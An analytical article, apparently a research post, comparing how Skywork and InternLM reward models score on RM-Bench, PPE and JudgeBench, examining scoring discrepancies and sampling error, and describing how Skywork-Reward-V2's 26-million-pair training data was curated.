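| Average, domains weighted equally | | 46.6 | 50.7 |
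| Average, prompts weighted equally | | 51.3 | 62.3 |

InternLM's lead comes almost entirely from mathematics, where style hardly affects its 20B model, which scores 64.9 on easy, 68.2 on normal and 67.4 on hard. In chat, the model's scores fall from 92.4 on easy to 73.4 on normal and 23.7 on hard, a steeper drop than that of Skywork's 8B model, so it is not resistant to style in general.

How the two companies trained their models may explain some of this. InternLM's separate instructions for each kind of task could help its reward model ignore presentation in mathematics. Most of Skywork's mathematics pairs rely on ArmoRM's scores rather than a check of the result. Nobody has tested either explanation directly.

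The reversal is much smaller when each domain has equal weight. Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 27B on Skywork's v0.2 pairs five times and scored it with the same equal weighting. It averaged 67.7 overall and 44.3 on hard. InternLM's 20B would lead a model like that by about one point overall instead of 4.5, and by six to eight points on hard instead of 21. I trust the direction of the reversal more than the size of the change in rank, particularly since only one point separates 2nd place from 7th in Skywork's comparison.

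Skywork's comparison also seems to understate the score of InternLM's 7B model. The 67.1 it lists is the same as in the RM-Bench paper, so Skywork probably copied it without changing the weighting. Weighted by prompt, like the other scores, it would be about 72.4, which would move the model from a tie for 18th place to 4th.

### Did Skywork's 8B model really get worse?

Surprisingly, Skywork's 8B v0.2 ranks last in the comparison, seven points behind v0.1. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the cleaning that produced v0.2 removed only 4,957 training pairs, about 6% of the total.

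Most of v0.2's drop from v0.1 is on the easy comparisons, where it loses about 19 points, compared with about two each on normal and hard. Weighted by prompt, v0.1 scores 89.7 on easy, 76.0 on normal and 51.3 on hard. The published scores for v0.2 are 70.5, 74.2 and 49.3.

That pattern makes little sense, because the model's accuracy falls by 25 points when the wrong answer is better presented, so it evidently favours good presentation. It should therefore score higher on easy, where the right answer is better presented, than on normal, but its printed easy score is lower. Only four of the 36 models in the RM-Bench paper score lower on easy than on normal, and those four either score higher on hard than on normal or drop by less than two points. The rough calculation used earlier would predict an easy score of about 91 for the 8B v0.2.

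New training runs support this. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the v0.2 pairs five times, and the resulting models averaged 86.2 on easy, 71.5 on normal and 46.6 on hard. The easy score varied by only about a point between runs. Skywork released different weights and may have used different training settings, but the data clearly does not produce an easy score near 70.

The gap is very probably a measurement or recording error. It may be a single wrong digit, 70.5 instead of 90.5, but the printed average uses the lower figure, so the error would have to have occurred before the average was calculated. A plausible easy score of 86 to 91 would give an average of about 70 to 71 and put the model around the middle of the table.

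The 27B model may have changed more than the 8B did, even though its average fell by only 0.9 points between versions. *RM-R1* (2025), which introduces reward models that reason before they judge, lists Skywork's 27B without a version number, which normally means v0.1. Its scores there are 78.0, 69.2 and 54.9, so its hard score is above chance. The hard score of 42.1 for v0.2 is unlikely to be a fluke, because the five new 27B runs on the same data gave similar results. If the older figures are right, v0.2 is much more sensitive to style than v0.1. Removing the overlapping pairs could have caused this, but so could other training changes.

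### Links to training results

Liu, Yao and colleagues also tested whether RM-Bench scores predict how well a reward model works in training. They took four reward models from the Allen Institute's Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset, and the four language models the institute had trained with them. All four language models started from Tulu 2 13B and were trained with the same algorithm and settings.

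Reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat produced language models that depended less on style. The team measured this dependence as the drop in each language model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, after a correction for length and Markdown. A similar test with AlpacaEval, which corrects only for length, gave the same result.

For mathematics, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the language models' results (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the first RewardBench. The paper's abstract calls the RM-Bench correlation strong, but its main text calls it moderate, which is more reasonable. The p-values are consistent with only twelve data points, from four models on three kinds of task, which is too few to show that RM-Bench predicts better than RewardBench. The team also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for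 code, reasoning that code answers usually share one style. That is sensible, but such choices make a good correlation easier to find.

Reward models with higher RM-Bench scores also did better at best-of-N selection on code and mathematics problems. But Liu, Yao and colleagues warn that these links may not hold for other base models or training methods. The four reward models in the training tests score only 52 to 60 on RM-Bench, well below Skywork's and InternLM's larger models, so the results are weak evidence of which of those would be better for training.

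## PPE: human votes and checkable answers

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, UC Berkeley, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two tests, one using votes by the public and the other using answers that a program can check. The Berkeley team also trained language models with nine well-known reward models, including two from Skywork and two from InternLM, and had the public compare the results. That tests these reward models more directly than the RM-Bench training experiments, which used four weaker ones.

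Skywork's 27B v0.2 still ranks high on human votes but drops slightly on checkable answers. InternLM's 20B ranks in the middle on human votes and near the top on checkable answers. In the training experiment, the only Chinese reward model that led to a clearly better chatbot was InternLM's 7B, which had the lowest RewardBench score of the four.

### What the two halves measure

The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these comparisons between 20 popular chatbots, removed personal data and harmful conversations, and kept 16,038. They chose strong chatbots that had already been through some form of RLHF, expecting their answers to be harder for reward models to judge. A reward model's score is the share of non-tied votes it predicts correctly.

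For the correctness half, the team took questions from five established tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can verify). Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each wrote 32 answers to every question they received. The team marked the answers right or wrong with unit tests, a symbolic mathematics solver and similar tools. It then dropped most questions that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, and kept 2,555 prompts.

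As in most of RM-Bench, the right and wrong answers to a prompt come from the same model. The models made all of these errors on their own, unlike the planted errors in RM-Bench's chat section. The main score is pairwise accuracy on five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer.

### The first-generation scores

| Model | Votes | Place among the 24 | Correctness | Place among the 24 |
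|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 27B v0.2 | 63.6 | 3 | 61.9 | 8 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 | 62.2 | 8 | 62.5 | 7 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.1 | 62.1 | 9 (tied) | 60.3 | 14 (tied) |
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | 62.1 | 9 (tied) | 60.0 | 17 (tied) |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | 61.0 | 14 | 63.0 | 5 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B v0.1 | 60.3 | 17 | 60.1 | 16 |
| InternLM2-Reward 1.8B | 57.3 | 22 | 53.6 | 24 |
| *GPT-4o (2024)* | 67.7 | – | 67.1 | – |
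| *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024)* | 67.3 | – | 69.2 | – |

In Skywork's comparison, all 24 reward models score within 11.9 points of one another on votes and 10.8 on correctness. Much of the spread on votes comes from QRM-Gemma, which tied for first on RewardBench 2 but scores 52.3 on votes. The other 23 models are within seven points of one another.

Sampling error is about 0.4 points on votes. On correctness it is between 0.4 and 1 point, because the five pairs from one prompt are not independent. Skywork's 27B v0.2 leads InternLM's 20B by 2.6 points on votes, so it probably predicts them better. InternLM's lead of 1.1 points on correctness is too small to rely on.

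GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general-purpose language models from 2024, beat all 24 reward models on both halves. On the first RewardBench, 17 of the 24 had beaten both. The comparison favours the two language models somewhat, since they read both answers side by side, while a Bradley-Terry reward model scores each answer alone. But both language models are weak judges by current standards, and the first generation of reward models still lost to them.

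Frick and colleagues found that always choosing the longer answer predicts 59.8% of the human votes, which is better than six of the 24 reward models. InternLM's 20B model beats this method by only 1.2 points, and Skywork's 27B v0.2 beats it by 3.8.

The ranking on human votes also depends on language. Only 55% of the prompts are in English, and 11% are in Chinese. On English prompts, Skywork's 8B v0.1 model scores 62.9 and InternLM's 20B model scores 59.3. On Chinese prompts, Skywork's model drops to 57.2 and InternLM's rises to 64.6, second only to Athene 70B among the reward models that Frick and colleagues tested. InternLM's model was trained on both English and Chinese preference pairs. RewardBench is in English only, so its scores don't reflect InternLM's strength in Chinese.

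### A discrepancy over Skywork's 27B model

Nine reward models have human-vote scores in both Skywork's comparison and the PPE paper, and seven match within 0.3 points. The largest mismatch is for Skywork's own 27B v0.1, which scores 60.3 in Skywork's comparison and 56.6 in the PPE paper. Its correctness scores are 60.1 and about 56, respectively. Neither paper explains the difference.

On PPE, Skywork's 27B was the worst of 13 reward models at predicting single votes but the best at ranking the 20 chatbots. The ranking built from its preferences had a correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking. Each chatbot appears in about 1,600 contests, so random errors in single contests mostly cancel out in a ranking, while a consistent bias does not. For example, the rule of picking the longer answer predicts more single votes than Skywork's 27B, but its ranking has a correlation of only 0.34 with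 the voters'.

This pattern suggests that something added random noise to the 27B model's scores. The cause could be how the Berkeley team ran the model, for instance the numerical precision they used, but nobody has confirmed this. If that was the cause, the same noise probably affected the training experiment.

### Why votes and correctness give different orders

Many prompts on LMArena's Chatbot Arena, such as requests for a poem or advice, have no single right answer. When a prompt does have a right answer, voters may be unable to check it and may choose the response that is clearer or looks more thorough. The PPE team note in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* that correctness and human preference do not necessarily align. LMArena's ranking of chatbots changed when it controlled for length and Markdown.

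Answer length accounts for part of the difference. Always picking the longer answer scores 59.8% on votes but 46% on correctness, and 31% on code, where the right program is usually the shorter one. A reward model that gives extra credit for length therefore does better on votes and worse on correctness.

Of the 24 models, Starling-34B ranks 6th on votes but 21st on correctness, while OffsetBias-RM, trained on data meant to counter such biases, ranks 21st on votes and 2nd on correctness. When voters preferred the shorter answer, Starling-34B agreed with them only 39% of the time, compared with 54% for OffsetBias-RM. The correlation between vote and correctness scores is 0.58 across all 24 models, but only 0.24 without the two that score lowest on correctness.

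InternLM's 20B does relatively well on correctness, and length does not explain why. In the PPE paper, it matches Skywork's 8B v0.1 on mathematics (70%) and graduate-level science (57%), and leads on general knowledge (68% to 64%) and code (58% to 52%). Its advantage here therefore comes from general knowledge and code, whereas on RM-Bench it came from mathematics.

Frick and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of up to 32 answers. With more answers, there is more likely to be a right one among them, but also a wrong one that the reward model scores too highly. Choosing among Claude 3 Haiku's answers, InternLM's 7B model picked a right one 56.5% of the time at its best number of answers, but only 46.2% with all 32. Skywork's 8B fell from 56.1% to 49.1%, and InternLM's 20B only from 58.6% to 57.0%. The 20B model is therefore the safest of the three for choosing among many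 answers to checkable questions.

Zhilin Wang's *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (2025) questions how useful the correctness half is. Developers can check these answers directly during training, so they need a reward model less for these tasks than for open-ended ones. Wang adds that training a model on checked answers from the same five tests could probably raise its score.

### The highest attainable score on votes

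A reward model can't get a perfect score on votes because people disagree. Suppose that, for every pair, 75% of visitors would prefer one answer and 25% the other. The test records only one visitor's vote per pair, so a reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would match 75% of the votes. One that picked it 80% of the time would score 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 65%.

Disagreement among voters also makes differences between reward models look smaller. Under the same assumption, Skywork's 27B v0.2, which scores 63.6, picks the majority's favourite about 77% of the time, and InternLM's 20B, which scores 61.0, does so about 72% of the time. The 2.6-point gap in scores therefore corresponds to a gap of about five points in how often the models agree with the majority.

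The real split among voters varies from pair to pair, and Frick and colleagues don't report how often voters agree. In Liu and colleagues' analysis of Skywork's newer training data, human annotation alone reached 81% agreement on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones, but those annotators were not Arena voters. The top V2 model scores 79.8 on votes, so the ceiling is probably at least about 80, unless that model had seen some of the votes in training. The correctness half has no comparable ceiling because a program decides which answers are right.

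A reward model that scores well below the ceiling can still be useful if its errors cancel out over many votes. According to Arena's *autoeval scores*, the site now trains a reward model on human preferences and uses it to give new chatbots a provisional rank in under an hour.

### Training language models with the reward models

To find out whether PPE predicts results in practice, Frick and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Of these, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena and the rest were MMLU-Pro and MATH questions that PPE does not use. Each of the nine reward models then scored all the answers. For each prompt, the answer it scored highest became the "chosen" answer, and a randomly selected lower-ranked one became the "rejected" answer.

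The team trained a separate copy of Llama on the answer pairs each reward model had labelled. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. DPO uses the reward model only to label the pairs. The team then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena anonymously, alongside three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days in September 2024.

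| Reward model used for training | RewardBench | PPE votes | PPE correctness | Arena Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | – | 66.6 | 69 | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene 8B | – | 64.6 | 62 | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| **InternLM2-Reward 7B** | 87.6 | 62.1 | 60 | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| OffsetBias-RM 8B | 89.0 | 59.1 | 64 | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 60.6 | 61 | 1189 (1181–1198) |
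| *None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct)* | – | – | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| **Skywork-Reward 8B v0.1** | 92.5 | 62.4 | 61 | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| **Skywork-Reward 27B v0.1** | 93.8 | 56.6 | 56 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| **InternLM2-Reward 20B** | 90.2 | 61.0 | 63 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4 340B | – | 59.3 | 61 | 1172 (1163–1180) |

The RewardBench scores in this table come from Skywork's comparison, which leaves out three of the nine models. Arena Scores use the same scale as chess ratings, so the 26-point gain from training with InternLM's 7B means voters would prefer the trained model to the original about 54% of the time. The other three Chinese reward models produced no detectable improvement. Correcting the Arena Scores for length and Markdown changed them by only a few points and left the four Chinese models in much the same positions.

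The failure of Skywork's 8B reward model is surprising because the model shares its backbone with the language model in the experiment, and Malik and colleagues later found that such a match helps in reinforcement learning. But they also saw results drop with a reward model trained only on Skywork's data when the prompts differed in kind from its training prompts. Most of Skywork's training prompts came from Llama models, while most prompts in this experiment came from real users, so a similar mismatch may have cancelled the advantage of the shared backbone.

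### Which benchmark scores predicted the result

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the Arena Scores. Accuracy on votes predicted the scores best, accuracy on correctness somewhat less well, and the ability to rank the 20 chatbots hardly at all.

This evidence depends heavily on the two Athene models. Four of PPE's nine authors also worked on Athene, and Wang notes that it is unclear whether Athene's training data resembled the benchmark. The correlation between vote accuracy and Arena Score, calculated from the scores in the table, is 0.71 for all nine reward models but 0.28 without the Athene pair. For correctness, it falls from 0.66 to about 0.38. The votes half of PPE also had an advantage as a predictor, because the final judges were visitors to the website that supplied its votes. With only nine results and dozens of combinations of measure and subject,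 some strong correlations would appear by chance.

Frick and colleagues found that the original RewardBench did worse, with its scores correlating negatively with the Arena Scores. Among these leading reward models, the higher scorers tended to produce less popular chatbots. The correlation is −0.84 for the six models with RewardBench scores in the table. Of those six, Skywork's 27B had the highest RewardBench score but gave no improvement, while InternLM's 7B had the lowest score and gave the largest improvement.

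That result does not show that a higher RewardBench score generally means a worse reward model, because the team deliberately chose popular models that did well on RewardBench, and the six scores span only about six points. Skywork's comparison covers a wider range. In it, RewardBench scores rise with scores on other benchmarks overall, but gains from about 80 to above 90 bring no consistent improvement elsewhere. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) likewise found, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, that scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of language models trained against the reward models.

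Frick and colleagues caution that their results apply to one language model and one training method. DPO uses a fixed set of answers, but in reinforcement learning the language model keeps writing new ones, which gives it more chances to exploit a reward model's weaknesses. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a high RewardBench score did not guarantee a useful reward model in 2024, but much weaker evidence that InternLM's 7B is generally better for training than Skywork's models.

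## JudgeBench: hard questions with one right answer

Like the correctness half of PPE, JudgeBench tests reward models on checkable answers, but its questions are harder and it has only 350 pairs. In Skywork's comparison of 24 models, its own 27B v0.2 ranks 2nd and InternLM's 20B ranks 5th. With so few pairs, most of the 24 models score too close together to separate, so these ranks are weaker evidence than those on the other benchmarks.

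### How the test builds its pairs

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* on the idea that if a language model answers a question correctly only some of the time, it will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. From the rest they made pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

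| Subset | Pairs | Source | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | MMLU-Pro | University-level exam questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options |
| Reasoning | 98 | LiveBench | Logic puzzles and similar problems |
| Mathematics | 56 | LiveBench | Competition problems |
| Coding | 42 | LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems |

An appendix to the paper gives 46 mathematics pairs, but the total of 350 and the published scores both require 56. For example, Skywork's 27B v0.1 scores 83.93% on mathematics, which is 47 out of 56, and no whole number out of 46 gives that percentage.

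For the knowledge subset, the team drew 100 questions from each of the 14 subjects. GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to 347 of the 1,400, and the team kept 11 per subject. The automatic checkers sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because of its formatting, which would have let a judge pick the right answer by its layout. GPT-4o mini therefore checked the answers too, and the team discarded any where the two checks disagreed.

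GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so they are similar in style. The right answers average 562 tokens and the wrong ones 561, so favoring longer answers, which helps on PPE's human votes, should make little difference here. The first RewardBench controlled less carefully for such clues. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that in the benchmark's mathematics pairs, the right answer often puts its result in a box, while the wrong one puts it after the word "Answer".

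Skywork's 27B v0.1 and InternLM's 20B score about 96 on the Reasoning section of the first RewardBench, which covers mathematics and code. But on JudgeBench's coding pairs, both get 21 of 42 right, as do Skywork's 8B v0.1 and InternLM's 7B. Guessing would average the same score.

### The first-generation scores

| Model | Skywork's comparison | Place among the 24, RewardBench → JudgeBench | Tan and colleagues, all pairs equal | Tan and colleagues, all subsets equal |
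|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 27B v0.2 | 66.5 | 4 → 2 | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward 27B v0.1 | 65.2 | 6 → 4 | 64.3 | 65.0 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | 64.3 | 14 → 5 | 63.4 | 61.9 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 | 62.9 | 7 (tied) → 14 | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.1 | 62.0 | 11 → 18 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | 59.4 | 17 → 21 | 59.4 | 59.8 |
| InternLM2-Reward 1.8B | 59.0 | 22 → 22 | – | – |

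Tan and colleagues tested four of the seven models themselves. Their official score weights every pair equally, while Skywork's paper averages the four subset scores. The last column averages Tan and colleagues' subset scores the same way, so it should match Skywork's own figures.

It does for the two Skywork models, to within half a point. InternLM's 20B scores 2.4 points higher in Skywork's comparison, and neither way of averaging explains the difference. With a score of 61.9, it would rank 18th instead of 5th. InternLM's 7B has exactly the official score, so Skywork may have copied that figure without changing the weighting, as it probably did on RM-Bench.

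### How much 350 pairs can tell

If the pairs are a random sample of such questions, the standard error of a 65% score is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 350), or about 2.5 points. Averaging the subsets equally raises it to about 2.9 points, because a quarter of the score then depends on only 42 coding pairs. Skywork's 27B v0.2 scored 66.5, with a 95% interval of about 61 to 72. The scores of 18 of the 24 models fall within that interval.

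The standard deviation of the 24 scores is 2.8 points. Chance alone would produce about that much spread if the models were equally good and made their mistakes independently. Since related models tend to make the same mistakes, chance probably accounts for somewhat less, and some of the differences are likely real. But a gap between two models would need to be roughly six to eight points to be convincing.

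By that standard, JudgeBench cannot separate 2nd place from 18th. Skywork's 27B v0.2 leads InternLM's 20B by 2.2 points, or about eight pairs. It leads InternLM's 1.8B by 7.5 points, which is probably a real difference. INF-ORM's first place, with 70.2, is also credible, mainly because it leads the 24 models on RM-Bench and on PPE's correctness half. InternLM's 20B is 5th on both of those tests, which are better evidence of its strength on checkable answers than its JudgeBench rank.

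To defend the size of their test, Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge subset from 154 pairs to 770, and six language models acting as judges kept the same order. But the judges' original scores ranged from 35 to 62, so the order was fairly easy to preserve. Three of the judges' scores still moved by more than four points, almost as much as the gap between 2nd and 18th place among the reward models. In *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, Zhilin Wang also calls the test too small to be precise.

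### Why judges and reward models are hard to compare

JudgeBench is mainly meant to test language models that read two answers and name the better one. These judges often favour an answer because of its position, so JudgeBench shows them each pair twice, once in each order. A pair counts as an error if the judge picks the right answer once and the wrong answer once, and as correct if it picks the right answer once and calls a tie once. A reward model scores each answer separately, so order cannot affect its scores.

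This rule makes judges look worse than reward models. Skywork's 8B judge, Skywork Critic, scores 53.4, while its 8B reward model, built on the same Llama model, scores 62.3. The critic gave contradictory answers on 18.9% of the pairs. It never answered with a tie, so exactly one of its two answers on each of those pairs was right. Half credit for those pairs would raise its score to 62.9, slightly above the reward model's. The 70B critic's score would rise from 57.4 to 66.6, above the 64.3 of Skywork's 27B v0.1 reward model.

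Tan and colleagues conclude that reward models generally do better than language models acting as judges. For Skywork's own models, the whole advantage comes from the rule for handling contradictory verdicts. That rule still makes sense for choosing a judge, since a verdict that depends on the order of the answers is of little use.

### Two averages, two winners

The choice of average matters most for the 40M variant of V2, Skywork's second generation. Its closest rival on JudgeBench in Skywork's paper is o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, at its "high" setting, which lets it think longest before answering. The subset percentages correspond to these numbers of correct pairs:

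| Subset | Pairs | V2 40M variant | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 123 (79.9%) | 104 (67.5%) |
| Reasoning | 98 | 77 (78.6%) | 88 (89.8%) |
| Mathematics | 56 | 50 (89.3%) | 49 (87.5%) |
| Coding | 42 | 36 (85.7%) | 42 (100%) |
| Total | 350 | 286 | 283 |

Liu and colleagues at Skywork average the four percentages, which puts o3-mini ahead by 2.8 points:

- V2 40M variant: (79.9 + 78.6 + 89.3 + 85.7) / 4 = 83.4
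- o3-mini (high): (67.5 + 89.8 + 87.5 + 100) / 4 = 86.2

The official method divides the number of correct pairs by 350, which puts the 40M variant ahead by 0.9 points:

- V2 40M variant: 286 / 350 = 81.7
- o3-mini (high): 283 / 350 = 80.9

Skywork weights the subsets equally, so one coding pair is worth 0.60 points and one knowledge pair 0.16, while the official method makes every pair worth 0.29. The 40M variant gains 19 pairs on knowledge and loses 6 on coding, so equal weighting makes Skywork's own model look worse. A mistake therefore seems a more likely explanation than an attempt to flatter the product. The same table contains another slip, a row labelled simply "o3-mini" that has the scores Tan and colleagues give for o1-mini, an older model.

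Wang also noticed the difference in averaging. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, he reports that the 40M variant scored 82% by the official method in his own test. He works at Nvidia, which makes competing reward models, so he had no obvious reason to favour Skywork.

A lead of three pairs is well within the noise. It would also disappear if contradictory verdicts earned half credit and o3-mini had contradicted itself on just six pairs, but Tan and colleagues do not report how often o3-mini did so. An Nvidia reward model was equally close. According to *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), it took first place on the official leaderboard in September 2025 with 81.4%, or 285 pairs.

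Later papers have used both averages. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) lists Skywork's 8B v0.1 at 62.5, the equal average of its subset scores, instead of the official 62.3. The gap is larger for some other models. GPT-4o scores 56.6 by the official method and 59.8 by the equal average, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* lists it at both figures in one table. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scores 73.1 and 78.8 by the same two methods. Comparing one model's equal average with another's official score can therefore create or hide a gap of several points.

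### Where reasoning models win

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and their developers train them heavily on problems with checkable solutions. Most JudgeBench questions are of this kind. Tan and colleagues also prompted the judge to work out its own answer first and then compare the two candidates with it, so a judge that can solve the problem can usually tell which candidate is right.

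The team tested four ordinary language models on both solving problems and judging answers, and a model's two scores were usually close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly, and GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. The two scores differed more within individual subjects. All four models were better at writing programs than judging them, but better at judging mathematics than solving it.

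| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | 62.3 | 69.4 | 66.1 | 50.0 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B v0.1 | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 |
| o3-mini (low) | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 |

The reasoning models' advantage over the first generation is largest in coding, followed by logical reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 beats Skywork's 27B by 43 points on coding and 16 on reasoning, but the two are level on knowledge and close on mathematics. InternLM's 20B is ahead of R1 on knowledge, but by too little to matter.

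In the two o3-mini rows, letting the model think longer, at high rather than low effort, adds 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but only about four each on knowledge and mathematics. This is most likely because longer thinking can help the model find a bug or a broken deduction but can't supply a fact it never learned. The model already did well on mathematics at low effort, so it had less to gain there.

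*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* ran a similar test with one small model, Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba, which was trained to judge pairs either immediately or after written reasoning. When the model reasoned before judging, its score rose from 58.6 to 77.6 on the reasoning subset, from 67.9 to 81.0 on coding and from 78.4 to 82.1 on mathematics, but fell from 62.6 to 61.9 on knowledge.

With reasoning, the model's overall accuracy rose from 65.1% to 72.4%. Across 700 judgements, two for each pair, it corrected 135 errors but changed about 84 correct verdicts to wrong ones.

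These results make the 40M variant's score surprising. It has only 8 billion parameters and rates an answer in a single pass, using about as much computation as a language model needs to write one token, while o3-mini at high effort writes thousands. Wang found the JudgeBench result the hardest of V2's results to believe. The 40M variant trails o3-mini on reasoning and coding, as expected, but makes up the difference with a 12-point lead on knowledge, where Wang found that its score depends partly on the format of the answers.

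## Skywork-Reward-V2 and its first places in July 2025

In July 2025 Skywork AI released Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The two best, both built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, beat every earlier open reward model in Skywork's comparison on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, PPE and JudgeBench. Skywork's best-known first-generation model, the 27B v0.2, had ranked from 2nd to 17th on the same tests.

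V2 is also a fairly clean test of how much training data matters. Its 8B Llama model uses the same backbone and plain Bradley-Terry loss as Skywork's first 8B model. Skywork used a much larger batch size for the final runs, but found that this sped up training without changing the final scores. Almost all of the improvement must therefore come from the preference pairs.

### From 40 million pairs to 26 million

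Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote the prompts, the answers or both for over 99% of the pairs. Nearly three quarters are about finding information or writing code, and over 95% are in English. Many of the labels were unreliable, and people could check only a small fraction of them.

Skywork first worked through about a million pairs in eight rounds, starting from the cleaned dataset behind its v0.2 models. For each pair, language models described the kind of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge that particular case. Human annotators then checked some of the pairs, using search engines and language models where necessary but making the final decision themselves. Skywork calls their labels "gold". Fewer than 20 people did this work over about nine months,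 at 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

Language models labelled the other pairs, and Skywork calls those labels "silver". Each round had three steps:

1. Skywork trained a reward model on the silver pairs and kept the version that agreed best with the gold labels.
2. It found the gold pairs that this model got wrong or was unsure about, and searched the unchecked pool for similar ones.
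3. Several language models labelled the pairs found in this search. Their prompts included up to eight similar gold pairs as examples. Each model judged a pair several times, and Skywork combined the verdicts, first within each model and then across models.

The number of similar pairs retrieved in the second step depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the answer the annotators chose. If p is 0.5 or less, the search returns eight pairs. Otherwise it returns 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a gold pair with p = 0.6 brings in four new pairs and one with p = 0.95 brings in one. Most of the labelling effort therefore goes to the kinds of pair that the reward model judges badly.

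Skywork used no human annotators for the roughly 39 million remaining pairs. It filtered them with two reward models, the best one from the earlier rounds and a "gold" one trained only on human-verified pairs. If the best model's preference matched a pair's original label, Skywork did not relabel the pair. Otherwise, language models relabelled it, with gold examples in the prompt. Skywork kept a pair only if its original label matched the gold model's preference and also matched either the best model's preference or the language models' label. After both stages, 26 million pairs remained.

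Annotators later checked a sample of the filter's decisions and agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. When Skywork used its first-generation 8B v0.1 as the filter, agreement was 69% and 57%, so the older model would have reversed many correct labels.

Skywork trained the 40M variant on the 26 million curated pairs plus flipped pairs from the 14 million it had discarded. Flipping a pair means swapping "chosen" and "rejected", which corrects the pair if its label was wrong. It can't help where two answers are equally good, because neither order is right. Liu and colleagues call the variant an experimental release and say they have not examined the flipped pool closely.

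Liu and colleagues list gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the labelling models, but both came out in August 2025, a month after V2, so the published account of the labelling can't be exact.

### V2's scores

| Benchmark | Skywork 8B v0.2 | INF-ORM 70B | V2 Qwen3 8B | V2 Llama 8B | V2 40M variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.7 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
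| RM-Bench | 64.7 (probably too low) | 75.4 | 82.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| PPE votes | 62.2 | 64.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE correctness | 62.5 | 64.4 | 75.1 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| JudgeBench | 62.9 | 70.2 | 73.4 | 80.0 | 83.4 |

INF-ORM had the best average of the 24 earlier models. V2's 8B Llama model beats it on every test with about a ninth of the parameters. It scores only 3.3 points higher than Skywork's 8B v0.2 on the original RewardBench, where there was little room to improve, but 12 to 21 points higher on RewardBench 2, PPE and JudgeBench. On RM-Bench it gains more than 20 points over v0.2, even if the older model's true score was about 71.

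Other earlier models outscored INF-ORM on some tests. Athene 70B, which Skywork left out, scored 66.6 on PPE votes and 69 on PPE correctness. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model that checks answers against written criteria, scored 82.1 on RewardBench 2, and the largest RM-R1 scored 83.9 on RM-Bench. Zhilin Wang's *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* gives 74% as the best earlier Bradley-Terry score on JudgeBench. The two V2 models built on Llama 3.1 8B beat all of these scores, while the Qwen3 8B model beats only Athene's.

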